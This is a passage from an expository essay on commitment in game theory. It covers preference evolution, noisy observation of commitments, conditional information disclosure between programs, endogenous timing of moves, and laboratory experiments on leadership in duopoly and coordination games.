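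Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya generalised this in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) by allowing any preferences over the outcomes of a symmetric game and varying the probability that players see each other's preferences. If players always see them, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players more if both used it. If players never see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, and every strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching alone, is stable even if it is inefficient.

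In the common-interest game, meeting at A is worth 2 each, meeting at B is worth 1 each and a mismatch is worth nothing. Everyone starts out playing B. Then a few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes and so are willing to play anything. If preferences are visible, the newcomers can play B with residents and A with each other. When they make up a share s of the population, they earn (1 − s) · 1 + s · 2 = 1 + s on average, while residents earn 1. The newcomers earn more however few they are, and their lead grows as they spread, until the whole population plays A. No later newcomer can then earn more than they do, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

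Newcomers for whom A is dominant would do even better among neutral residents, who would see their preference and play A. But they would get nothing from residents for whom B is dominant, whereas the indifferent newcomers succeed against both kinds of resident.

Newcomers with hidden preferences can't tell each other from residents, so they have to treat everyone alike. If they play B, they earn 1, the same as everyone else. If they play A, they get 2 from each other and nothing from residents. When their share of the population is s, they average 2s and residents average 1 − s, so they fall behind unless they make up more than a third of the population from the start. Below that share, residents have no reason to switch to A, because B is still their best response.

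Suppose each newcomer independently recognises another with probability p and plays A only when it does. When two newcomers meet, each gets 2 if both recognise each other, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Their average payoff is 3p² − 2p + 1, which is higher than the residents' payoff of 1 only if p is above two thirds.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found, however, that some strict equilibria can fail at *any* positive level of visibility, so low visibility does not protect every bad equilibrium. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. Suppose newcomers cooperate only with opponents they recognise as newcomers. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 10, so newcomers as a group gain 9 each time one recognises another, even if the recognition isn't mutual. They always defect against residents, so they lose nothing to them. Newcomers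 therefore earn more than residents on average, however rarely they recognise each other.

A change of preferences may not work if others get only an unreliable signal of it. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if players get an almost uninformative signal about each other's preferences, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often the signal arrives. In the prisoner's dilemma, newcomers who acted on such a signal would cooperate with residents almost as often as with each other. Residents would therefore benefit from this cooperation almost as much as the newcomers, but only the newcomers would give up payoff to cooperate.

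### When like meets like

Selfish preferences win under secrecy only in certain conditions. Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, list three: the population is very large, people don't know each other's preferences, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The last condition often fails, because people tend to deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their culture. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the chance that someone with a rare new preference meets another such person, minus the chance that anyone else meets one. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

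Their 2012 paper finds that the preferences that survive in secret are partly moral. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff from playing x against y. A person with degree of morality κ maximises

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the person would get if the other player did the same thing. Alger and Weibull connect this with Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everyone to act. The stable degree of morality, κ, equals the index of assortativity, σ.

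In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the first term by 1 − κ and raises the second by 9κ, so a person cooperates if κ is above 0.1. Newcomers who cooperate in a population of defectors succeed at the same threshold for σ. While rare, they meet each other with probability σ and get an average payoff of 10σ, which is higher than the defectors' payoff of 1 if σ is above 0.1.

Unlike benevolence, morality of this kind can also make a stag hunter hunt the stag when he is sure that his partner won't. He values the hare at 3 and the stag at 4κ, so he hunts the stag if κ is above 3/4. By the same calculation, a person in the common-interest game abandons B if κ is above 1/2.

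Moral newcomers gain without changing anyone else's behaviour, because the benefits of their good behaviour sometimes go to people who share their preferences, while residents almost never meet a newcomer. The result is therefore encouraging for someone deciding whether to become more moral in secret only if the people they deal with are likely to make the same change. Alger and Weibull point out that the moral preferences they model fit some laboratory behaviour, such as giving money to strangers and contributing more to public goods than self-interest justifies, but they didn't fully analyse the experimental data.

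### When the follower sees the leader imperfectly

An opponent might also see a commitment but sometimes misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs:

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
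|---|---|---|
| Leader: S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C is dominant for the leader, so if the players choose simultaneously, both play C and each get 4. If the follower can see the leader's action perfectly, the leader does better by committing to S, because the follower responds with S and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's action, which is right 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it treats a signal of C as an error and plays S anyway. The leader can then get 6 by switching to C, so both playing S is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both play C and the follower ignores the signal.

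Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed equilibria. In one such equilibrium of Bagwell's example, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a misreading of S or an accurate report of C, so the follower is indifferent between S and C. The follower plays S whenever the signal is S and about 49% of the time when it is C. The leader expects about 4.99 from either action, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy shows that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

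There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and expects about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the equilibrium favourable to the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the defence of commitment to games with more players. Except in games with specially chosen payoffs, at least one outcome that players would reach by reasoning backwards under perfect observation still approximately holds when observation is slightly noisy.

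Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on students in Berlin, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each level of noise. When signals were wrong 1% of the time, 13 leaders chose the commitment in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When signals were wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's argument fits the hesitant start with 10% noise, but leaders committed more as they gained experience, which is the opposite of what he predicted. (Five rounds is a short time in which to learn.)

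A follower may also have to give up some payoff to observe the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even if this amount is small, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's action were hidden. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to look, so the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. It can also do so if the follower chooses how precisely to observe, as *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows for contests.

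Noise causes a different problem in coordination games. Bagwell showed that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous game. In Chicken, Row insists and Column yields in one of these, so Row can still get 3. But in another, Column insists whatever signal it receives, and Row, expecting this, yields. Row could have ruled this out by moving first if Column observed its move perfectly. With noise, Row can rely on getting its way only if both players expect it to, although van Damme and Hurkens's reply suggests that a 1% error shouldn't eliminate the advantage of moving first.

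### Readable code and selective disclosure

A computer program can offer unusually good evidence of its preferences, because another program may be able to read its source code. The other program still has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. A program that shares its code may also reveal information it would rather keep private, such as the worst deal it would accept.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate the danger with two countries on the verge of war over territory. To put numbers on their example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 makes one offer. If it thinks Country 2 has only a 20% chance of being strong, its best offer is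 0.2, which a weak country accepts and a strong one refuses. War with a strong Country 2 leaves Country 1 with 0.2 on average, so both sides would prefer a split of 0.7 for Country 2 and 0.3 for Country 1.

A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. In many models, agents disclose such information if they can prove it. The strongest disclose first, so others take silence as a sign of weakness, which gives the next strongest a reason to disclose too. Here, however, inspectors would also discover Country 2's weak point, and Country 1 could use that knowledge for a sneak attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight.

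DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2 commits to admit inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. If Country 1 hasn't, it learns nothing, and Country 2 punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such conditional commitments, any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and withheld their information. These include efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure sometimes can't reach.

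DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that programs could keep private information safe in practice by separating the code for their strategy from the code for what they know. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full but report only their commitments and the information the agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems are yet transparent enough for this, and that neural networks trained separately may be unable to understand each other's commitments. Even agents that could read each other perfectly would need to choose among the many equilibria that the theorem allows. If one country's device accepts only a 0.7 to 0.3 split and the other's accepts only 0.65 to 0.35, the countries may still go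 to war.

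## When does a player gain by committing early, and when by waiting?

The two countries go to war because each sets its device before it knows the other's terms. If one had published its terms before the other set its device, the other could have accepted them. The models so far have mostly fixed the order of moves in advance, with one player leading or both acting at once. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1990), the players instead decide when to act.

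### The action commitment game

Hamilton and Slutsky's action commitment game has two periods. In period 1, each player either commits to an action it cannot later change or waits, without knowing what the other is doing. In period 2, a player that waited sees what action, if any, the other committed to, and then acts. If both waited, they choose simultaneously, as in the original game. There is no penalty for waiting.

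Committing early influences the other player's choice, but only if the other is waiting. A player that waits can give its best response to what the other has done, but it loses the chance to influence that choice. The better option therefore depends on what a player expects the other to do.

In the battle of the sexes, Row gets 2 from meeting at its favourite, A, and 1 from meeting at Column's favourite, B. Suppose Row thinks Column will commit to B with probability q and otherwise wait. If Row commits to A, it gets 2 when Column waits and nothing when Column commits, so it expects 2(1 − q). If Row waits, it gets 1 when Column commits. When both wait, it gets 2/3 on average, assuming they then play the mixed equilibrium. Committing to A is better than waiting if q is below 4/7, or about 57%.

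Choosing when to commit is also a coordination problem, because each player wants to commit if the other waits and to wait if the other commits.

The next table shows the payoff from each role in the four standard games. The leader commits to its best action, and the follower responds. In the last column, the players choose simultaneously and cannot tell which equilibrium to expect, so they play the mixed equilibrium.

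| Game | Leader | Follower | Simultaneous mixed play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Battle of the sexes | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

In all four games, a player gets a higher payoff by leading than from mixed play. In the common-interest game and the stag hunt, it doesn't matter who leads, because both players get the best payoff in the game either way.

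In the battle of the sexes, the follower gets 1, which is half the leader's payoff but more than the 2/3 it could expect from uncoordinated play. A player that can't lead is therefore better off if the other does. In Chicken, the follower also gets 1, but this is less than the 1.5 it would expect if neither player committed. A Chicken player therefore has reason to commit both to get the leader's payoff and to avoid being the follower.

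### Which equilibria survive when players choose their timing?

*Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) uses the common-interest game to show that it is surprisingly hard to justify the conclusion that players who can commit early will always meet at A, even though any leader would choose A. Each player has four strategies: commit to A now, commit to B now, wait and play A if the other player also waits, or wait and play B if the other player also waits. A player who waits responds to any commitment the other has made. Both players always get the same payoff, so one number per cell is enough.

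| | A now | Wait, then A | Wait, then B | B now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A now | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait, then A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait, then B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B now | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original mixed equilibrium disappears. If Column commits to an action picked at random, Row does better to wait and match it. But if Row is going to wait, Column has no reason to randomise, because it can commit to A and Row will follow.

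Van Damme and Hurkens prove that in nearly all two-player games, a mixed equilibrium can be the overall result only if neither player would earn more as a leader, assuming that followers always give their best response. None of the four mixed equilibria in the earlier table meets this condition, but the one in matching pennies does. In that game, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A leader always loses, so both players wait and randomise.

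Players can still randomise over both what to do and when to do it. In one equilibrium of the common-interest game, each player commits to B with probability 8/15, commits to A with probability 1/15 and waits with probability 6/15. Each player's expected payoff is 14/15, which is more than 2/3 but less than the 1 they would get by always meeting at B.

Both players committing to B at once is also an equilibrium. If the other player plans to wait and then choose A, "B now" gives 1, because the other will see B and match it, whereas "wait, then B" gives 0. A player who fears confusion after mutual waiting therefore has a reason to commit to B immediately, if it expects the other to do the same. Van Damme and Hurkens show that this equilibrium passes several standard tests for ruling out equilibria that small mistakes would upset.

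The bad equilibrium of the stag hunt is weaker. Hunting hare gives 3 whatever the partner does, so a hunter gains no protection by committing to it early. Waiting with a plan to hunt hare also guarantees 3, and it gives 4 if the partner has committed to the stag. If neither hunter commits to hare, either can commit to the stag and be sure of 4. Van Damme and Hurkens use a similar game to show when the worse equilibrium fails. That equilibrium can survive their test if a player's action in it would give less against some other choice by the opponent. B meets this condition because it gives nothing against A, but hunting hare doesn't.

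Even in the common-interest game, a player has reason to commit to B only if it is unsure what will happen in period 2. Suppose both players are certain that they would play B if both waited. Waiting then gives a player 1 if the other commits to B, 2 if the other commits to A, and 1 if the other waits. Committing to B gives 1, 0 and 1 in the same three cases, so it is never better than waiting and sometimes worse. If neither player therefore expects the other to commit to B, each can safely commit to A and get 2.

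Van Damme and Hurkens turn this reasoning into a definition. An equilibrium is *commitment-robust* if players who are certain to play it after mutual waiting would still reach it when they can commit early, and small mistakes in period 1 wouldn't upset the result. They prove that this amounts to a simple test: no player could do better as a leader than it does in the equilibrium. Both playing A passes, and so does both hunting the stag. (Robert Rosenthal had proposed a similar test in 1991, but he let leaders commit to probabilities as well as actions. That can only improve a leader's prospects, so fewer equilibria pass.)

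A commitment-robust pure equilibrium is at least as good for both players as every other pure equilibrium, but it needn't be the best outcome available. Suppose the players of matching pennies can also choose a third action. Each loses half a penny if both choose it, and a whole penny if only one does. A leader would choose the third action, since showing either side of the coin would lose it a whole penny, and the follower would then choose the third action too. Both choosing it is therefore commitment-robust, although they would break even on average if they waited and randomised over the two sides of the coin.

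Van Damme and Hurkens admit that their definition is somewhat artificial, because it allows for mistakes in period 1 but not in period 2. They offer a second argument for A, based on gradual adjustment. If players expect only the three strategies other than "B now", then "A now" gives them 2 for certain, whereas "B now" gives at most 1. Players who adjust by responding to what they expect will therefore never return to "B now" once they abandon it. They can easily abandon it, because waiting does as well as "B now" when everyone is committing to B, and once more than half of them wait, committing to A does better. This argument suits a population that learns by experience better than it suits two players who meet once and each expect the other to commit to B.

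Most games have no commitment-robust equilibrium. In each pure equilibrium of the battle of the sexes and Chicken, one player gets a payoff of 1 and would get more by committing first. The mixed equilibria aren't robust either, because both players would rather commit first. The test explains why players disagree about timing in these games, but it doesn't predict what they will do.

### The battle of the sexes with an early move

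If Row commits to A and Column waits, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true with the roles reversed. But two players in identical positions may have no way of agreeing who leads. The natural prediction for them is a symmetric equilibrium, in which both use the same probabilities. To find it, one needs Row's payoffs from each pair of choices in period 1:

| Row's payoff | Column commits to A | Column commits to B | Column waits |
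|---|---|---|---|
| Row commits to A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Row commits to B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row waits | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

The 2/3 in the corner assumes that the players fall back on the mixed equilibrium after mutual waiting. Let f be the probability that a player commits to its own favourite, g the probability that it commits to the other's favourite, and h the probability that it waits. Row expects

- 2(1 − f) from committing to its own favourite;
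- 1 − g from committing to Column's favourite;
- f + 2g + (2/3)h from waiting.

Row is willing to mix only if all three are equal. Since f, g and h add up to 1, the solution is f = 8/15, g = 1/15 and h = 6/15, and each player expects 14/15. These numbers are the same as in the common-interest game, because Column's probabilities must leave Row indifferent and Row's payoffs are the same in both games.

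The equilibrium has to include some players who commit to the other's favourite. If nobody did, players would commit to their own favourites with probability 4/7, the threshold found earlier, and each would expect 6/7. A player could then do better by committing to the other's favourite, which would give 1 for certain because the other would either have committed to it too or be waiting to match.

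The players fail to coordinate if both commit to their own favourites (probability 64/225), if both commit to each other's (1/225), or if both wait and then choose differently (20/225). The total is 85/225, or about 38%, compared with 56% when they can't commit early. The option to commit early raises the expected payoff from 0.67 to 0.93. About three quarters of the remaining failures occur when both players commit to their own favourites.

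How much early commitment helps depends on how badly the players would otherwise coordinate. Suppose that whenever neither commits early, they toss a coin that both can see, so they always match and expect 1.5 each. If early commitment is possible, each is tempted to commit, since leading is worth 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits to its own favourite with probability 1/3, so they fail to match one time in nine and each expects only 1.33. In Chicken, the option to commit early lowers the expected payoff even if the players would otherwise fall back on mixed play.

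### Who leads when the players differ?

Identical players have to randomise or rely on luck, but a difference between them may suggest a leader. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, start from Schelling's remark that a player may refrain from committing for fear that the other will commit too. They use risk dominance to determine which of two firms has less to fear from this.

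Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce of the same good. The price is 30 minus total output, and each unit costs 6 to make at one firm and 10 at the other. As a leader, the low-cost firm would produce 14 and the high-cost firm 8. The table shows the profits for each combination of choices when each firm can either commit to its output as leader or wait.

| Profits (high-cost firm first) | Low-cost firm commits | Low-cost firm waits |
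|---|---|---|
| High-cost firm commits | −16, 28 | 32, 64 |
| High-cost firm waits | 9, 98 | 28.4, 87.1 |

The high-cost firm gains only 3.6 by committing against a rival that waits, and loses 25 by committing against one that has committed. It should therefore commit only if it thinks the chance that the other will commit is below about 12%. The low-cost firm gains 10.9 or loses 36 in the same cases, so its threshold is about 23%. The equilibrium in which the low-cost firm leads is risk-dominant, because the product of the two firms' losses from deviating is 272 there (10.9 × 25) and 128 in the equilibrium in which the high-cost firm leads (3.6 × 36).

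This is only a shortcut, because a firm can commit to any output, not just the leader's. For games with more than two actions, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance using the tracing procedure, in which each player starts with uncertain beliefs about the other and works out its best response. It then gradually gives more weight to what the other player would do given that player's own beliefs, until their plans form an equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens apply this procedure to the full game and again find that the low-cost firm leads.

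When firms compete on price, a firm can do better by waiting than by committing early. *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) studies two firms whose products are similar but not identical. The leader sets a high price to encourage its rival to do the same, and the follower then sets whatever price is best for itself. If the firms' costs are close enough, each would rather follow than lead, though both would rather have a leader than set prices simultaneously.

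The low-cost firm still ends up leading. In the tracing procedure, each firm initially expects the other to commit to a price but doesn't know which, so both plan to wait. As each realises that the other also plans to wait, committing becomes more attractive. The low-cost firm is the first to switch to committing, because it gains less from following and can predict its rival's price more accurately.

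If the two firms' costs are close, the high-cost firm can earn more as a follower than the low-cost firm earns as the leader. Van Damme and Hurkens point out that the low-cost firm might then want to raise its own costs, if it could do so credibly. It would be modifying itself to be less capable so that the other firm has to go first.

In the price-setting game, the shortcut of letting each firm only commit to its leader's price or wait gives the wrong answer. Under that restriction, risk dominance selects the high-cost firm as leader. The full game also allows safer commitments at intermediate prices, and the low-cost firm switches to one of these before its rival does, so it leads instead. A small change in what players can commit to may therefore change who leads. Risk dominance also can't select a leader when the players are symmetric, as in the price-setting game with identical costs,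 the symmetric battle of the sexes, or symmetric Chicken.

### When does a commitment take hold?

In the action commitment game, an early action is fully binding as soon as a player takes it, but many real commitments become binding gradually. For example, a firm that announces a new factory can cancel cheaply before it buys the land, but not after it has built the walls.

Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, model players who can change their minds as often as they like before a deadline, but incur a penalty each time. The penalty is small at first and rises as the deadline approaches. A position becomes a commitment when a player would lose more than it could gain by reversing it. The penalties determine who is bound first, so there is no need to assume who moves first.

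Suppose each player in the battle of the sexes starts at its own favourite. Either could gain 1 by switching to the other's, minus a switching loss that grows over time. If this loss passes 1 on Monday for Row and on Tuesday for Column, then from Monday Row can no longer gain by switching, but Column can for another day. Column foresees this and does best to switch early, while its loss is smaller. Row gets its favourite because its switching loss rose sooner, even if Column announced a position first.

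Caruana and Einav show that games with two players and two actions have only one equilibrium if players reason backwards from the deadline, and that this equilibrium doesn't depend on the order or timing of moves. A player may still delay, even though everyone can see everything and switching actions lowers a player's payoff. Caruana and Einav also apply the model to a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market.

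This result removes much of the uncertainty in the battle of the sexes, but it assumes that each player knows how the other's penalty for switching will grow. If each believed it would be locked in first, both could stick to their preferred actions until the penalty was too large for either to switch.

### Preferences as early moves

A preference that makes one action dominant works like a commitment, so the calculation for the battle of the sexes also applies when players choose their preferences. Suppose each player can adopt a preference that makes A dominant or one that makes B dominant, or stay neutral, and each then sees the other's choice. Staying neutral corresponds to waiting, and the payoffs are the same as in the timing game. Each player therefore adopts a preference that makes its own favourite action dominant with probability 8/15, adopts one that makes the other's favourite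 dominant with probability 1/15, and stays neutral with probability 6/15.

Other preferences change how a player responds without fixing what it does, and they make simultaneous commitment less dangerous. In the earlier duopoly, where the price is 1 minus total output, a leader produces 1/2. If both firms commit to that output, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. If each firm instead adopts a hostile weight on its rival's profit, the equilibrium weight under Lecouteux's rule is −1/3. Each firm then produces 3/8 and earns about 0.094, which is well above zero but less than the 0.111 each would earn if both were neutral. Each hostile firm still partly accommodates the other by cutting its output when the other expands.

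Flexible preferences can also let both players lead at once. In the public good game with complements, a player that stayed neutral did better than one that became benevolent alone, much as price-setting firms do better by following than by leading. If one player had fixed its effort, the other could have done no better than to wait and choose its best response. But a benevolent player keeps adjusting its effort to the other's, so the neutral player gains by becoming benevolent too.

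A player gains nothing by changing its preferences once the other player's action is fixed, because its original preferences already lead it to the best response. But if the other player has adopted preferences that still let it respond, a late change can influence what that player does. Changing first is therefore a decisive advantage only if the change leaves the first player unable to respond.

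Finally, the action commitment game assumes that a player who waits sees the other's commitment perfectly. This is less likely when the commitment is a preference than when it is a factory or a published price.

### Do people lead when they can?

Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, tested the action commitment game with students in Berlin. In the main sessions, 30 participants played 30 rounds as firms that each chose an output between 3 and 15, with a new random opponent each round. The price was 30 minus total output, and each unit cost 6. If both firms produced the simultaneous equilibrium output of 8, each would earn 64. A leader would produce 12 and earn 72, and its follower would produce 6 and earn 36.

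With these payoffs the game has three pure equilibria. Either firm can lead while the other follows, or both can commit to 8 immediately. Hamilton and Slutsky dismissed the last equilibrium because waiting seems at least as good as committing to 8. Van Damme and Hurkens point out in their 1993 paper that this is true only if the firms are sure to choose 8 after both have waited.

Participants committed in period 1 in 61% of cases, but only about one in ten of those commitments was to the leader's output of 12. The most common early choices were 8 and 10, each accounting for about a quarter of early commitments. The next table shows some of the resulting outcomes, based on figures compiled from the experiment in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013).

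| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both firms produce 8 or 9, at whatever time | 23.8% |
| Leader produces 12, follower produces 6 | 0.9% |
| Leader produces 10 or 11, follower produces 7 | 6.5% |
| Leader produces 10 to 12, follower produces more than its best response | 11.9% |
| Both commit early, one to 10–12 and the other to 8 or 9 | 12.6% |
| Both commit early to 10–12 | 6.3% |

The exact outcome that theory predicts for a leader and a follower hardly ever occurred, partly because nothing distinguished the firms, which made coordination difficult, and partly because of how followers behaved. A follower maximising its own profit would cut its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produced, but the actual followers *raised* theirs by about 0.15 units on average. Committing to 12 was a mistake against such followers, because by the line that Huck and colleagues fitted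 to the data, the leader would face a follower producing about 8.8 and earn roughly 38, much less than 64.

Followers also rewarded restraint, and early commitments to the cooperative outputs of 6 and 7 rose from 9.9% in the first half to 24.4% in the second. Huck and colleagues suggest that people dislike doing worse than the other player, like responders who refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. A follower known to resent greedy leaders has preferences that depend on the leader's action, and these can protect it even if it doesn't move early.

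Carvalho and Santos-Pinto explain the results by limited reasoning. In their cognitive hierarchy model, level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players think everyone else is level 0. They can't influence someone who acts at random, so they wait and respond, producing 8 if the other player has also waited. Level-2 players think the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1. They would like to commit to 12 against a level-1 player, who would respond by producing less, but a level-0 player might already have committed to a high output. If level-1 players are common enough, level-2 players compromise by committing to 10.

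This explains why players often committed to 10 and why some waited and then chose 8. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto estimate that participants took an average of 1.29 steps of reasoning in the first five rounds and 1.69 over the whole experiment, close to the 1.5 typical of other games. Their model fits better than one in which players mix equilibrium play with random choices, but it has to allow for errors. Without errors, level-2 players commit to 10 only if the average number of steps is at least 1.58, which is above the estimate for the first five rounds, and the model doesn't explain why so many players committed to 8.

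They also mention risk dominance as a possible reason why firms so often produced 8, but this looks like a mistake. A firm loses nothing by waiting when its rival has committed to 8, so the product of the firms' losses from deviating is zero for the equilibrium in which both commit to 8. Van Damme and Hurkens found that the leader-follower equilibria risk-dominate it.

*Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (Fonseca, 2019) reports that a 2005 experiment by Fonseca, Huck and Normann gave firms different costs and had them choose outputs, but again produced little leadership. Most participants committed in period 1, and the most common outputs were those of the simultaneous equilibrium. In another variant, firms first announced when they would produce and then chose their outputs in that order. Theory predicts that both firms will choose the first period, but *Endogenous Timing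 in Duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2006) found that many chose the second.

Fonseca's own experiment used prices, where the case for coordination is stronger. Both firms do better with a leader than without one, and risk dominance selects the low-cost firm as leader, which also gives the higher total profit and the smaller gap between the two firms. Fonseca set unit costs at 2 for one firm and 8 for the other, and ran 30 rounds with six groups of randomly matched players and with six fixed pairs.

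| Timing | Random opponents | Fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm leads | 23% | 44% |
| High-cost firm leads | 10% | 5% |
| Both commit early | 6% | 8% |
| Both wait | 61% | 43% |

The low-cost firm led much more often than the high-cost firm, as van Damme and Hurkens predict. Players who met the same partner repeatedly seem to have coordinated better, although Fonseca ran the two treatments at different universities five years apart, and six pairs is a small sample. In one of those pairs, both players waited in most rounds so that they could both set high prices.

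With random opponents, the most common result was that both firms waited. In fixed pairs, this was almost as common as the low-cost firm leading. Both firms waiting isn't an equilibrium, but the players had little reason to avoid it. Under Fonseca's demand and cost functions, the low-cost firm would earn about 182 points as a leader and 181 if both firms waited and set their equilibrium prices. In practice, low-cost firms with random opponents averaged 175 when they committed early and 180 when both waited. Fonseca suggests that players may also wait because it reduces their uncertainty about what the other will do.

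## When does the option to commit help players coordinate?

When Fonseca's participants played random opponents, both players usually waited instead of committing. An unused option to commit can still affect the outcome, because each player knows what the other could have done with it. Dutta and Ishii (2013) argue in *Coordinating by Not Committing* that two players who can commit will reach the best equilibrium in some coordination games, including the stag hunt, and may do so without committing to anything.

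### Deleting actions, renouncing and staying passive

In the action commitment game, a player either fixes one action or waits. Dutta and Ishii give players more choices and more time. Before two players play an ordinary game, they go through a series of commitment periods. In each period, every player that still has the power to commit does one of three things, at the same time as the other:

- it deletes some of its actions for good, at a small cost each time;
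- it renounces, which is free and means that it keeps its remaining actions but can never delete any of them;
- it stays passive, which is also free.

Each then sees what the other did. A passive player can still delete actions in the next period if the other has just deleted something or renounced. The commitment periods end when nobody still has the power to commit, or when everyone who has it stays passive in the same period. The players then choose simultaneously from the actions they have left.

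Dutta and Ishii look for subgame perfect equilibria, in which the players' plans form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. They also assume that players may randomise in the final game but not during the commitment periods.

### Why both hunters go for the stag

In the earlier stag hunt, players get 4 each for catching the stag together, 3 for hunting a hare, and nothing for hunting the stag alone. Suppose a player who deletes an action loses 0.1. Dutta and Ishii's theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only games in which no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. But each player has only two actions, so the argument is short enough to check directly.

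Suppose both hunters commit to hare, so that each gets 2.9. If one of them holds back instead, it will see the partner's commitment, hunt hare as well and get 3. Each would therefore rather save the cost, and joint commitment to hare unravels. (So does joint commitment to stag, since a hunter whose partner has committed to it can follow for free and get 4 instead of 3.9.)

A single hunter has no reason to commit to hare either. That would give it 2.9, while committing to stag would give it 3.9, because the partner would see the commitment and hunt stag too.

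If both hunters stay passive and expect to hunt hare, each gets 3, but either could get 3.9 by committing to stag. Committing is also better if they expect to randomise in the final game, since the mixed equilibrium is also worth 3. If one hunter has renounced, the other can still commit to stag in the next period, and will do so rather than accept 3. So in every equilibrium of this kind, both end up hunting stag. In the simplest, both stay passive, expect to hunt stag and get 4 each.

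In van Damme and Hurkens's analysis of the common-interest game, joint commitment to B could survive because committing and waiting gave the same payoff. The cost also breaks that tie.

The option to commit works even when no one uses it, because a hunter who expects hare would do better by committing. A hunter can therefore infer that a partner who doesn't commit expects the stag. Dutta and Ishii compare this with models in which a player can publicly burn money before a game, and choosing not to burn any shows that the player expects to do well without doing so. Those models no longer predict the efficient outcome if both players can burn money at once, but Dutta and Ishii's result still holds when both can commit at once.

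They prove the same result for every game without ties in which the two players rank all outcomes in the same order, and for a family of larger stag hunts. In these stag hunts, each action belongs to one equilibrium, and both players rank the equilibria alike. Also, if a higher-ranked action is better for a player than a lower-ranked one against some action by the other player, it is still better when the other player switches to a higher-ranked action.

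### What happens without each assumption

If deleting an action had no cost, a hunter whose partner had committed to hare would get 3 whether or not it committed too, and the bad equilibrium would return. Dutta and Ishii note that without the cost, every pure equilibrium of the original game survives. The cost can't be too large either, because a hunter who expects hare won't accept a cost above 1 to raise its payoff from 3 to 4. The bad equilibrium also returns if committing saves something. If a fixed rule costs slightly less to follow than a flexible one, a hunter whose partner commits to hare does strictly better by committing to hare as well, so both remain committed to hare.

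The power to renounce makes no difference in the two-action stag hunt, where staying passive does just as well. It matters when there are more actions. Dutta and Ishii give an example with four equilibria, in each of which the players choose matching actions:

| Both play | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 13 |

Suppose neither player can renounce, and both start by deleting A and D, intending to play B. A player gains nothing by staying passive, because it expects to delete the same two actions one period later, and if it still didn't, they would play C. So both delete at once, which lowers their payoffs, and end up at B, far below D. A player that can renounce can avoid this by doing so, because nobody can then expect it to delete anything. The other player, now the only one able to commit, will make sure that they do at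 least as well as B, and the player that renounced gets there without the loss from deleting. Since each would rather renounce than delete, the plan fails.

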